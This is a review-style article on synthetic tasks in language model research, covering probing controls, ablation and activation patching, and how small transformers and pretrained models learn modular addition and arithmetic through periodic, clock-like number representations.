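# Synthetic tasks in language model research, for understanding mechanisms and for improving capabilities

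## Synthetic tasks and the two uses researchers make of them

A synthetic task is one whose data come from a rule that a researcher wrote or chose, so the researcher knows the correct answer to every example and the structure behind it. Examples include adding numbers modulo a prime, making legal moves in a board game, closing brackets in the right order, and recalling facts about invented people. Since about 2020, researchers have given many such tasks to transformers, the kind of neural network used in current language models.

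Researchers use synthetic tasks in two ways. Some want to explain how a model works, so they pick a task they understand completely and work out from the model's internal numbers how it arrives at its answers. Others want a better model, so they train it on data generated by the same kinds of rules, hoping that it will then learn language, code or reasoning better or from less text.

Synthetic tasks follow a known rule, which helps both researchers who study a model's mechanisms and those who want to improve its capabilities. In the parity task, for example, a model reads a string of ones and zeros and must report at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. The task requires few intermediate quantities, and a few lines of code can compute them for any string, so a researcher can check a proposed explanation against the true values. Nobody can list the intermediate quantities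 a model needs to continue a newspaper article. Researchers can also use the rule to generate new tests. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small models on parity and two other tasks with sequences of 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 120. Researchers who want training data can use an algorithm to generate as much as they have the computing power to use, at any difficulty, whereas the volume of available web text is levelling off, according to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026).

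### Roots in artificial grammars

Synthetic tasks were in use before the transformer. In the 1960s the psychologist Arthur Reber used small artificial grammars to study how people pick up patterns without instruction. Twenty years later researchers gave the same material to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) describes a recurrent network with a simple form of memory, in which the values of the internal "hidden" units at one step become extra input at the next.

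Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, built on an earlier report of Elman's network design. They trained a network with only three hidden units to predict the next letter in 60,000 strings from one of Reber's grammars. Each letter occurs at two places in that grammar, with different successors, so the current letter alone is not enough to determine which letters can follow. They then tested the network on 70,000 random strings, of which 0.3% were grammatical. It accepted every grammatical string and rejected all the others.

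They also grouped the hidden units' values by similarity and found that the groups matched the nodes of the grammar, which they could recognise because they knew the grammar. But networks with more hidden units than the task required could pass the same tests without forming groups that matched the nodes so clearly. Perfect performance therefore did not show what a network had learned, and working that out is still the central difficulty in explaining a model.

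Other researchers applied recurrent networks to more complex grammars. *Which Neural Network Architecture matches Human Behavior in Artificial Grammar Learning?* (2019) lists work from Giles and colleagues in 1992, on finite-state grammars, to Gers and Schmidhuber in 2001, on context-free and context-sensitive ones. Similar studies of transformers followed around 2020, including *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020). A formal language is a set of strings that an exact rule defines. In the same year, as Jiang recounts, Hahn proved that a transformer's attention mechanism cannot handle parity on ever longer strings unless the model grows with them. Many more such results followed, and they often seemed to contradict each other. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, reconciled many of them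 by setting out their different assumptions.

The use of synthetic tasks for training developed alongside this work. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) cites papers from 2021 onwards in which researchers trained language models on artificial data, often from formal languages chosen to imitate some property of natural language.

### Three things called synthetic data

The word "synthetic" causes trouble, because researchers apply it to three kinds of material.

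Procedural data are training data generated by an explicit algorithm. Examples include random digits followed by the same digits in order, or a series of additions to and removals from a stack followed by the stack's final contents. The data contain no facts about the world, and every answer is correct by construction. Jiang and colleagues use "procedural" only for these data and "synthetic" for the output of trained models, but many other papers do not make this distinction.

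Text written by language models differs from procedural data in that it carries the subject matter of ordinary prose and no rule guarantees that a given sentence is correct. Niklaus and colleagues had models rewrite web pages as tables, tutorials, lists of questions and answers, or mathematical word problems, and released a dataset of 486 billion tokens (words, pieces of words or single symbols). *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares rewritten web pages with model-written textbooks. Niklaus and colleagues are referring to this kind of text when they call synthetic data a standard component of language model training, so their remark is not evidence that procedural data are widely used.

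Researchers also write artificial prompts for an ordinary model. The best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), studied GPT-2 small, which OpenAI had trained on web text. Its prompts follow the pattern "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is Mary, the name that occurs only once. The researchers filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) still uses the templates, with 100 sentences for each of 15 templates in each of two name orders, or 3,000 in total.

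Procedural data and artificial prompts both count as synthetic tasks because a rule determines the correct answers. Model-written text has no such rule, so it does not count. Artificial prompts give researchers less control than procedural data because the rule covers only the test sentences. GPT-2 learned how to handle those sentences from text that nobody designed for the purpose.

### How a transformer processes a sequence

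In one synthetic task, the model reads some digits and must then write them in reverse, as in the sequence 7 2 5 | 5 2 7. Each digit is a token, and so is the bar. A language model does next-token prediction, which means it uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. After 7 2 5 | 5, the correct next token is 2. Training makes many small adjustments to the model's weights, the numbers that define it, and each adjustment raises the probability of the token that did come next. The digits before the bar are random, so no model could predict them. This is a good reason to count errors only after the bar, as Jiang and colleagues do for tasks of this type.

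The model first turns the token at each position into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, each with two parts.

Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one. At the second 5 in the example, some head has to copy the 2. A head compares a "query" computed at the current position with a "key" computed at each position it can draw on, and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. It then adds information from those positions to the current one, in proportion to the weights. If nearly all the weight falls on the 2, the model can use that digit in its prediction.

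The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer transforms the information at each position separately. In the reversal task, it could use the number of digits already written to work out the position of the digit to fetch next. Researchers have to find out whether a particular trained model works this way.

If *h* stands for the numbers at all positions, one layer computes

*h*′ = *h* + attention(*h*), and then *h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′),

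apart from a rescaling step that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of models, also leave out of their formulas. Every part adds its result to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. That is convenient, because it lets them separate what each part contributed. After the last layer the model converts the numbers at the final position into a score for each possible token, and the scores into probabilities. All the intermediate numbers are the model's activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends.

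Researchers usually train language models in stages. Pretraining is the long stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is shorter, further training on a narrower task or dataset. To measure how well a model predicts, researchers take the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next and average −ln *p* over all of them. This average is the loss, or the validation loss when the text was held out from training. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better for both. A model that spreads its probability evenly over ten digits has a loss of about 2.30 and a perplexity of 10. If it always gives the right digit a probability of one half, its loss is about 0.69 and its perplexity is 2. Because both measures come from an average over all tokens, neither shows which abilities a model has gained.

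### Probes and their controls

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property from a model's activations. For the reversal task, a researcher could record the activations at the bar for thousands of sequences, train a probe to predict the first digit, and test it on new sequences. If the probe succeeds, the first digit can be decoded from the activations at that point, but the model may not use it. As Barez and colleagues point out, activations can carry leftover information that no later step uses. A probe can also fail even though the digit is present, because the digit may be encoded in a form too complicated for the probe to decode.

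Even the modest claim that a property is decodable needs a control, because a probe with enough capacity can memorise an association that is not in the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same probe on a second task with arbitrary labels, such as a randomly chosen part of speech for each distinct word. They define the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the arbitrary one. On part-of-speech labels, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) measured a selectivity of about 41 points for a simple linear probe and 24 for a more flexible one. It also questions the method's assumption that activations cannot encode the random labels. If each word keeps one label, activations that identify the word also largely determine the label.

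Another control is an untrained network. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland found that before any training, their network's hidden values formed clusters by current letter, with subdivisions for earlier letters. The wiring alone had produced these clusters, so a probe for earlier letters might well have succeeded on that network even though it had learned nothing.

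Neither control helps when the property coincides with something else in the data. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter language model, to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. The probes reached 100% accuracy, but each type of reasoning came from a different benchmark. When the researchers removed from the activations whatever could be predicted from the benchmark's identity and two features of format, accuracy fell to chance. The drop was partly inevitable, because benchmark and reasoning type coincided perfectly and removing one also removed the other. The experiment shows that the 100% accuracy was not evidence that the model encodes types of reasoning, but it leaves open whether the model does. In a synthetic task, a researcher can avoid this problem by writing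 every example in the same format.

### Ablation and activation patching

To learn whether a model uses a component, researchers interfere with it. In ablation, they remove or neutralise the component and see what the model can no longer do. If the reversal model fails without a certain head, it needed that head, or at least could not immediately compensate for its loss. The results can depend on how the component is removed. Wang and colleagues found that setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on its usual average value, so they replaced the output with an average over similar sentences.

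A small effect when a component is ablated is hard to interpret, because the component can matter in normal operation and still appear dispensable. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, other heads took over the copying.

Ablating a piece of information is harder than ablating a component. A common procedure finds the direction in the activations that a probe reads and deletes only that direction. Jiang tested whether this removes the information by training a new probe afterwards. In a small transformer that tracked the depth of nested brackets, the model lost close to a third of its accuracy after the deletion, yet the new probe recovered the depth perfectly. This can happen when the activations hold the same information more than once. For example, suppose they hold a value *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy.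 Deleting that copy leaves (0, *y*), so a new probe can still recover *y*, and whether the model still succeeds depends on which copy it uses. Jiang then kept deleting directions until no linear probe did better than chance. Two pretrained models that Jiang had fine-tuned on these tasks lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, compared with less than 3% when the same number of random directions were deleted. Information stored in a nonlinear form could still remain after this procedure.

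Activation patching tests whether activations in one run of a model cause a given output by replacing them with activations from another run. For example, a researcher can run the reversal model on 7 2 5 | 5 and on 7 9 5 | 5, save one head's output at the last position of the second run, and insert it at the same place in the first. If the prediction changes from 2 to 9, that activation influences the output, and because the inputs differ in only one digit, it must have carried information about that digit. Synthetic tasks make such matched pairs easy to produce. Wang and colleagues used a refinement of the method, which patches single routes between components, to trace the Mary-and-John behaviour to 26 attention heads. These heads form a circuit, a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

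A successful patch shows that an activation affects the model's output on the inputs tested, but not how the model computed that activation. Patches to only a few directions within the activations need particular care. Such a patch can shift the output just as changing the chosen feature would, yet work through a pathway that is dormant when the model runs undisturbed. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) examined this problem on the same Mary-and-John sentences.

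## How a small transformer does modular addition, and whether large models do the same

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number. A clock wraps around at 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In general, *a* + *b* modulo *p* is the remainder after dividing *a* + *b* by *p*. Researchers have analyzed small networks trained on this task and produced one of the most detailed explanations of how a trained model computes its answers. Others have since asked whether every network that learns the task uses the same method, and whether language models trained on ordinary text use it for arithmetic.

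### Training on addition modulo 113

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Each input has three tokens: *a*, *b* and an equals sign. At the equals sign, the model scores each of the 113 possible answers and outputs the highest-scoring one. The numbers are given as 113 unrelated symbols, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. The layer has four attention heads and an MLP with 512 neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is negative.

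There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The researchers trained the model on 30% of them for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs, and tested it on the rest. They also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so weights stay large only if they keep lowering the loss.

The model soon answered every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for thousands of epochs. Then, after about 10,000 epochs, it rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues first reported this pattern in 2022, in small transformers trained on several algorithmic tasks, and called it grokking. The late rise is puzzling because the training loss is already close to zero by then, so further training seems unlikely to change the model much.

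### Adding numbers by adding angles

Nanda and colleagues examined the trained weights and found that the model turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. The algorithm has four steps.

1. The model represents *a* by the two values cos(*w*ₖ*a*) and sin(*w*ₖ*a*), where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/*p*, and it represents *b* in the same way. The two values give the position of a clock hand that has moved *a* steps, each of them *k*/*p* of a full turn. The whole number *k* is the frequency. The model uses a few frequencies side by side.

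2. The attention heads and the MLP layer combine these values into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, following two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*w*ₖ*a*) cos(*w*ₖ*b*) − sin(*w*ₖ*a*) sin(*w*ₖ*b*)

   sin(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*w*ₖ*a*) cos(*w*ₖ*b*) + cos(*w*ₖ*a*) sin(*w*ₖ*b*)

   A full turn brings the hand back to where it was, so the wrapping around needs no step of its own.

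3. For each candidate answer *c*, the output weights compute

   cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) cos(*w*ₖ*c*) + sin(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) sin(*w*ₖ*c*).

For a given candidate, cos(*w*ₖ*c*) and sin(*w*ₖ*c*) are fixed numbers, so this takes only a weighted sum. The result reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

4. The model adds up the results for its different frequencies, with a weight *α*ₖ for each. The score for *c* is therefore the sum over *k* of *α*ₖ cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

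Take *p* = 7 and the sum 5 + 4, which should give 2, and use only *k* = 1. One step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°. That puts 5 at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. By the first identity, the cosine of the summed angle is (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), or about −0.22, and by the second its sine is about 0.97. These values belong to an angle of 102.9°, which is exactly two steps. The candidates then score as follows:

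| Candidate *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With seven numbers on the circle, the correct answer scores well above the rest. With 113, the steps are so small that the closest wrong answers score cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. A model could widen the gap by multiplying all its scores by a large factor, but matching the trained model's loss would take a factor of around 10,000, and weight decay penalizes weights that large. Switching to a different single frequency would not help either. Because 113 is prime, every frequency puts the numbers on the same 113 points in a different order, so two wrong answers are always right next to the correct one.

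But these wrong answers differ for each frequency, which is why adding several frequencies works. The trained model used *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5, and the highest-scoring wrong answer, 16 places away, would score only about 2.6.

### Checking the algorithm against the weights

A model could answer every pair correctly by some other method, so Nanda and colleagues checked whether the weights and activations matched what the algorithm would produce. They first looked for periodic patterns. At *p* = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, but only six were appreciably present in the embedding table, which converts each number token into a vector. Later parts of the model used five of those six. Attention weights and neuron activations also varied periodically with the inputs.

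They then examined the table of weights that lead from the 512 neurons to the 113 scores. Ten patterns, the cosine and sine of each of the five frequencies, reproduced this table with an error of less than 0.55% of its size. Along each of the ten corresponding directions, the matching cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) or sin(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) explained more than 90% of the variance in the neurons' activity. The formula in step 4, with five fitted weights, explained 95% of the variance in the model's scores across all pairs and candidates. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple expression in sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in their activity.

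These findings show that the activations match the algorithm, and ablations showed that the model depends on what the algorithm describes. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. The loss was already below one millionth, so this reduction matters only because it shows that the model needed nothing outside the algorithm to get its answers right. Deleting the ten directions from the neurons' activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that a model gets by giving all 113 answers the same probability. Replacing the activations of the 433 orderly neurons with the values that the fitted expressions predicted did not change accuracy.

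### What happens before accuracy jumps

Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could watch it form during training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually ahead of a sudden change in behaviour. The restricted loss is the loss after keeping only the five key frequencies in the scores, so it measures how well the model would do with the algorithm alone. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing those five frequencies from the scores, so it measures how well the model would do without the algorithm.

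Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases. During memorisation, up to about epoch 1,400, the excluded loss fell with the training loss while the restricted loss stayed high, because the model was memorising the training pairs without using the five frequencies. During circuit formation, which lasted until about epoch 9,400, training and test loss hardly moved, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The model was building the algorithm and coming to rely on it for pairs it had already memorised. During cleanup, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers, and the total size of the weights and the test loss both dropped sharply. Accuracy jumped in this last phase, thousands of epochs after the algorithm had begun to form.

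This also explains why the model keeps changing after it has fitted the training pairs. Both methods fit the pairs, but the algorithm uses smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. Consistent with this, the models did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation, and the delay disappeared with enough training data. Researchers can compute the progress measures only after training, once they know the final frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

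In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied why a network settles on some frequencies and not others, using a simpler network with no attention, trained on addition modulo 23. Before training, a neuron's random weights contain a little of all 11 possible frequencies. During training all of these grow, but at different rates, until one dominates. Each frequency has a phase, the starting point of its wave, in the neuron's incoming weights and another in its outgoing weights. Training brings the outgoing phase to twice the incoming one, and the frequency that comes to dominate tends to be one that starts out strong and already close to this relation. He and colleagues compare this to a lottery whose tickets are drawn at initialisation. They proved the result for a network that squares each neuron's input and starts from small weights, whereas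 the networks in their main experiments set negative values to zero.

They justify the substitution by replacing the neurons' usual function with others after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with squaring and with the absolute value, but fell to about 4% when the neurons passed their input on unchanged.

Their account of grokking also has three stages, but they do not match the earlier ones. In the network of He and colleagues, the weights were still growing when the test loss began to fall, whereas in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues they had been shrinking for thousands of epochs by then. The order may well depend on the setup, since He and colleagues used a different architecture, trained on 75% of the pairs and applied twice as much weight decay. In both accounts, weight decay removes what the algorithm does not need.

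### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues' algorithm is now usually called the "clock", a name from *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). In that paper, Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. The first was a standard model, and it learned the clock. In the second, they fixed the attention to always weight both numbers equally, so the attention heads could only add the representations of *a* and *b*. The heads could not help multiply them, which the clock requires in step 2.

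This second model also learned to add perfectly, but by a method that Zhong and colleagues call the pizza. It too places the numbers on circles, but then takes the midpoint between *a* and *b*, which lies inside the circle. The midpoints for all pairs with the same sum lie on one straight line through the centre, so the model can find the answer from which pair of opposite "slices" contains the midpoint. The midpoint's direction, *t*, gives half of the summed angle, and the MLP layer has to double it. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, and neurons that cut off negative values are well suited to computing absolute values.

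The score for *c* at one frequency then becomes

|cos(*w*ₖ(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The second factor is the clock's score. The first depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are, and can be used to tell the two methods apart. In the example with *p* = 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 give 2. The clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases, but the pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 and only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre.

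Zhong and colleagues found this dependence in the scores of the model with fixed attention. When they kept just one of its circles, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. The model also needed more circles to make up for its weakness on opposite pairs. It was right on 32.8% of pairs with one circle and 91.4% with three. It needed all six to reach 100%, while the clock model needed only three.

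They then trained many models with attention between fixed and fully learned. As attention became freer, the models switched from pizza to clock, and wider models switched only at a higher degree of freedom. Some models in between may use both methods, on different circles.

Many of their models did neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly arranged the numbers in circles by the researchers' strict criterion, and among models with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. The rest had lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. A complete explanation of one trained network is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both solve the same task perfectly.

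The training procedure can also change how many neurons carry the computation without changing the algorithm. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks without attention on addition modulo 31, using many different rules for updating the weights. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same Fourier-based computation. Their checks ruled out the pizza algorithm, so a lack of attention does not by itself lead to it. With a standard optimiser, about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer carried the computation. Rescaling the learning signal to be equally strong for every neuron raised this to 254. The more widely spread circuits withstood the deletion of neurons better, while the concentrated ones adapted to subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that had hardly been used before.

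### One algorithm or several

Modular addition is one of a large family of tasks that involve applying a mathematical group's operation to two of its elements. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third and obeys a few simple rules. The whole numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another, where the operation is doing one rearrangement after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) used this family to test whether networks trained on similar tasks learn similar solutions.

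"A Toy Model of Universality" proposes one algorithm for all finite groups. The elements of a group can be represented by matrices, chosen so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two elements. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b*, multiplies them, and scores each candidate *c* by how close the product is to the matrix for *c*. For modular addition, the matrices describe rotations, and this is the clock algorithm.

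In a network trained on rearrangements of five objects, two such sets of matrices explained 85% of the variance in the scores, and using only that part of the scores lowered the test loss by 70%. But networks trained from different random starting points used different sets, and different numbers of sets. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share a general principle (weak universality) but not the particular circuits (strong universality).

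*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander and colleagues, 2024) disputed even the weaker claim. Cosets are equal-sized blocks that a group divides into. Modulo 6, for example, the numbers that leave the same remainder on division by 3 form the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), Stander and colleagues trained networks on rearrangements under the same conditions as Chughtai and colleagues and found that the networks work out which cosets the answer belongs to, without multiplying matrices. If that is right, an explanation can fit most of a network's output and pass ablation tests yet still misdescribe the computation.

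McCracken and colleagues later argued that a looser notion of cosets also covers modular addition, including the clock and pizza algorithms. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which allows a calculation modulo a composite number to be split into smaller ones. For example, 91 = 7 × 13, so a sum modulo 91 can be worked out from its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. If those remainders are 3 and 10, the answer is 10, the only number below 91 that has both. Each remainder picks out a coset, and the answer is where the cosets overlap.

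A neuron tuned to one frequency does something similar to splitting the modulus by a factor, even when the modulus is a prime such as 113 and can't be split. It responds to a set of numbers that are close together on the circle when arranged in that frequency's order. McCracken and colleagues call this set an approximate coset. Each neuron narrows the answer down to such a set, and the sets for several frequencies overlap at the correct answer.

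They also worked out how many frequencies this takes. Suppose a network uses *m* frequencies chosen at random and adds their cosines with equal weights. With probability at least *ρ*, the correct answer then beats every wrong one by more than *δm*, as long as

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2*ρ*)) / (ln(π/*δ*) − 1),

where *n* is the modulus. For *n* = 113, four random frequencies give at least an even chance that the correct answer leads by more than a tenth of the maximum score. Because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of *n*, a handful of frequencies is enough even for large moduli. The number of frequencies in trained clocks, pizzas and networks without attention did grow in this way. Networks trained modulo 66 also preferred frequencies that correspond to exact cosets, which fits the idea that they approximate the theorem.

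The unified account leaves out how the weights produce the waves, which is where the clock and the pizza differ. Someone who wants to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong needs to know which of the two it uses. Whether all these networks run "the same algorithm" therefore depends partly on how much detail the word "algorithm" should cover. Experiments can, however, settle whether approximate cosets also turn up in other groups. McCracken and colleagues had evidence for modular addition and, from Stander and colleagues, for rearrangements, but did not test the groups in between.

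Transformers also grok multiplication modulo a prime, but it seemed at first to be an exception to this pattern. Furuta and colleagues (2024) found that the trained models used every frequency, with no small set standing out. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, traced this apparent difference from addition to the order in which earlier analyses had listed the numbers.

For every prime *p*, there is a number whose powers leave every nonzero remainder when divided by *p*. For 7, one such number is 3, and its powers from 3⁰ to 3⁵ leave the remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. The exponent that produces a remainder is that remainder's discrete logarithm. Multiplying two nonzero remainders means adding their discrete logarithms, as with ordinary logarithms, except that the addition wraps around at *p* − 1. For 5 × 4 modulo 7, the discrete logarithms happen to be 5 and 4. Their sum modulo 6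 is 3, and 3³ leaves remainder 6, the same as 20.

Nguyen trained the architecture used by Nanda and colleagues on multiplication modulo 113 and sorted the numbers by discrete logarithm before looking for frequencies. Four frequencies then stood out, and 496 of the 512 neurons concentrated more than 85% of their strength on a single frequency. No neuron did so when the numbers were in their usual order. The pattern appeared for ten different primes and in about 80% of runs with different random starting points. Nguyen reports no ablations, so the evidence that the model computes this way is weaker than for addition. Negative results still call for caution, since a model can look disorganised only because the researcher analysed it in the wrong coordinates.

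### Periodic numbers in pretrained models

Like the small transformer, language models trained on ordinary text represent numbers with waves. The periods are mostly 2, 5 and 10, so numbers with the same last digit share part of their representation. Researchers disagree about how these models use the waves to compute a sum, which is part of a wider dispute over how far results from small models carry over to large ones.

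In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou and colleagues found periodic number representations in GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and Phi-2, and extended the analysis to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The 63 strongest frequencies in the number tokens were the same in every model, which was not true of randomly chosen tokens. Probes designed for a wave-like code recovered a number's exact value from most layers with over 90% accuracy.

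Štefánik and colleagues also compared probes trained on numbers in natural sentences with probes trained on artificial arithmetic prompts. In a small Llama model, the probes trained on sentences worked on both kinds of text, but those trained on artificial prompts did not transfer well to sentences. So even a correct finding about how a model handles artificial prompts may not hold for ordinary text.

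Periodic patterns also arise more easily than these results suggest. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in a text corpus. To test whether the peaks are useful, they trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text, then trained linear probes to read a number's remainder from its token embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probes for the remainder modulo 10 scored 85 on a transformer and close to 0 on an LSTM, an older recurrent design, even though the LSTM had the stronger peak at period 10.

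A peak in the frequency spectrum shows only that the average embedding differs from one remainder to the next. Numbers with the same remainder may still be so scattered that the groups overlap, and Fu and colleagues proved that this can happen however strong the peak is. They criticise Nanda and colleagues, among others, for inferring modular structure from a frequency spectrum. The criticism applies to arguments that rest on the spectrum alone, but not to the ablations in the small transformer, which showed directly that the model needs its five frequencies.

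Fu and colleagues also investigated where the usable structure comes from. When they swapped the number sequences between texts, so that numbers no longer fitted their context, the score for remainders modulo 10 fell from 85 to 29, but the peaks did not change. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to how common each number is, the score fell to chance. Transformers therefore seem to learn usable remainders from what appears alongside numbers in text.

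Training on arithmetic can also produce these waves, depending on how the model splits numbers into tokens. The researchers trained transformers from scratch on nothing but addition, with up to three digits per token. When the models added nine-digit numbers, they had to do modular addition, because each output token wraps around at 1,000 and the excess carries to the next token. These models reliably developed usable waves. When the sums were small enough to fit into one token, nothing wrapped around, and the results varied with the optimiser and the random starting point. The number base also matters, as models trained on addition in base 15 developed waves with periods of 3, 5 and 15.

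### How pretrained models compute a sum

Accounts of the computation itself differ more. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) summarises Zhou and colleagues' account, in which the MLP layers use low-frequency waves to approximate the size of the answer and the attention layers use high-frequency waves to work out remainders. Ordinary addition needs both, because remainders alone cannot distinguish 14 from 114.

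Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that models place numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a direction along which the numbers increase. In their account, the model manipulates the helices for *a* and *b* to produce the one for *a* + *b*. This method comes closest to the clock algorithm. Bolton and colleagues note that the helix is causally involved in addition.

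Nikankin and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025). They identified the circuits behind simple arithmetic in several language models and sorted the important neurons by what makes them respond. One neuron might respond when an operand falls within a certain range and raise the scores of answers that fit. No single neuron identifies the exact answer, but their combined effects give it the highest score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and argue that the models have neither memorised the sums nor learned a general algorithm.

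These descriptions are more similar than they sound. A neuron that responds whenever the sum leaves a certain remainder on division by 10 can be seen as a heuristic on its own, or as part of a wave with period 10 when grouped with neurons for other remainders. The accounts differ on whether the neurons work together systematically enough to count as one procedure that holds for all inputs.

Models' errors give some indirect evidence. Bolton and colleagues had five small language models multiply nearly 17,000 pairs of numbers. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit and the correct one were both odd or both even 93% of the time, compared with 44% by chance. This would be expected if the model tracked whether a digit is odd or even separately from its exact value, as a wave with period 2 would allow. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and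 Gemma models, and the researchers did not look inside any of the models. The results therefore support the idea of separate periodic signals in at most one model.

The closest test of the clock in a pretrained model uses months, weekdays and hours, which wrap around. Engels and colleagues had already found that language models arrange weekdays and months in a circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as in an ordinary sum, and only later converting 14 into February. With the small transformer's method, it could instead turn August halfway round a circle of 12.

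They first located the addition in the MLP of the model's 18th layer. Just before this MLP, they could change the model's answer by patching in a different month or a different number of months. Just after it, patching these inputs no longer worked well, but patching the result did. They then patched between tasks. Activations from the prompt "6+8=", inserted into a question about months, made the model answer February. Activations from the question about August, inserted into an unrelated sum, made the model complete it with 14, or sometimes 114. Across many such questions, the patched model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, over 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month. At this point in the network, the model still distinguished between 3 and 15, although both lead to March.

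The researchers also looked for the circle of months where the model adds the two numbers, but did not find it. The answer's circle appeared only from about layer 22 onwards. At layer 18 they instead found waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, the same ones the model uses for plain addition. They could steer the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours by changing these waves, though they had to make the changes ten times stronger than the model's own signals.

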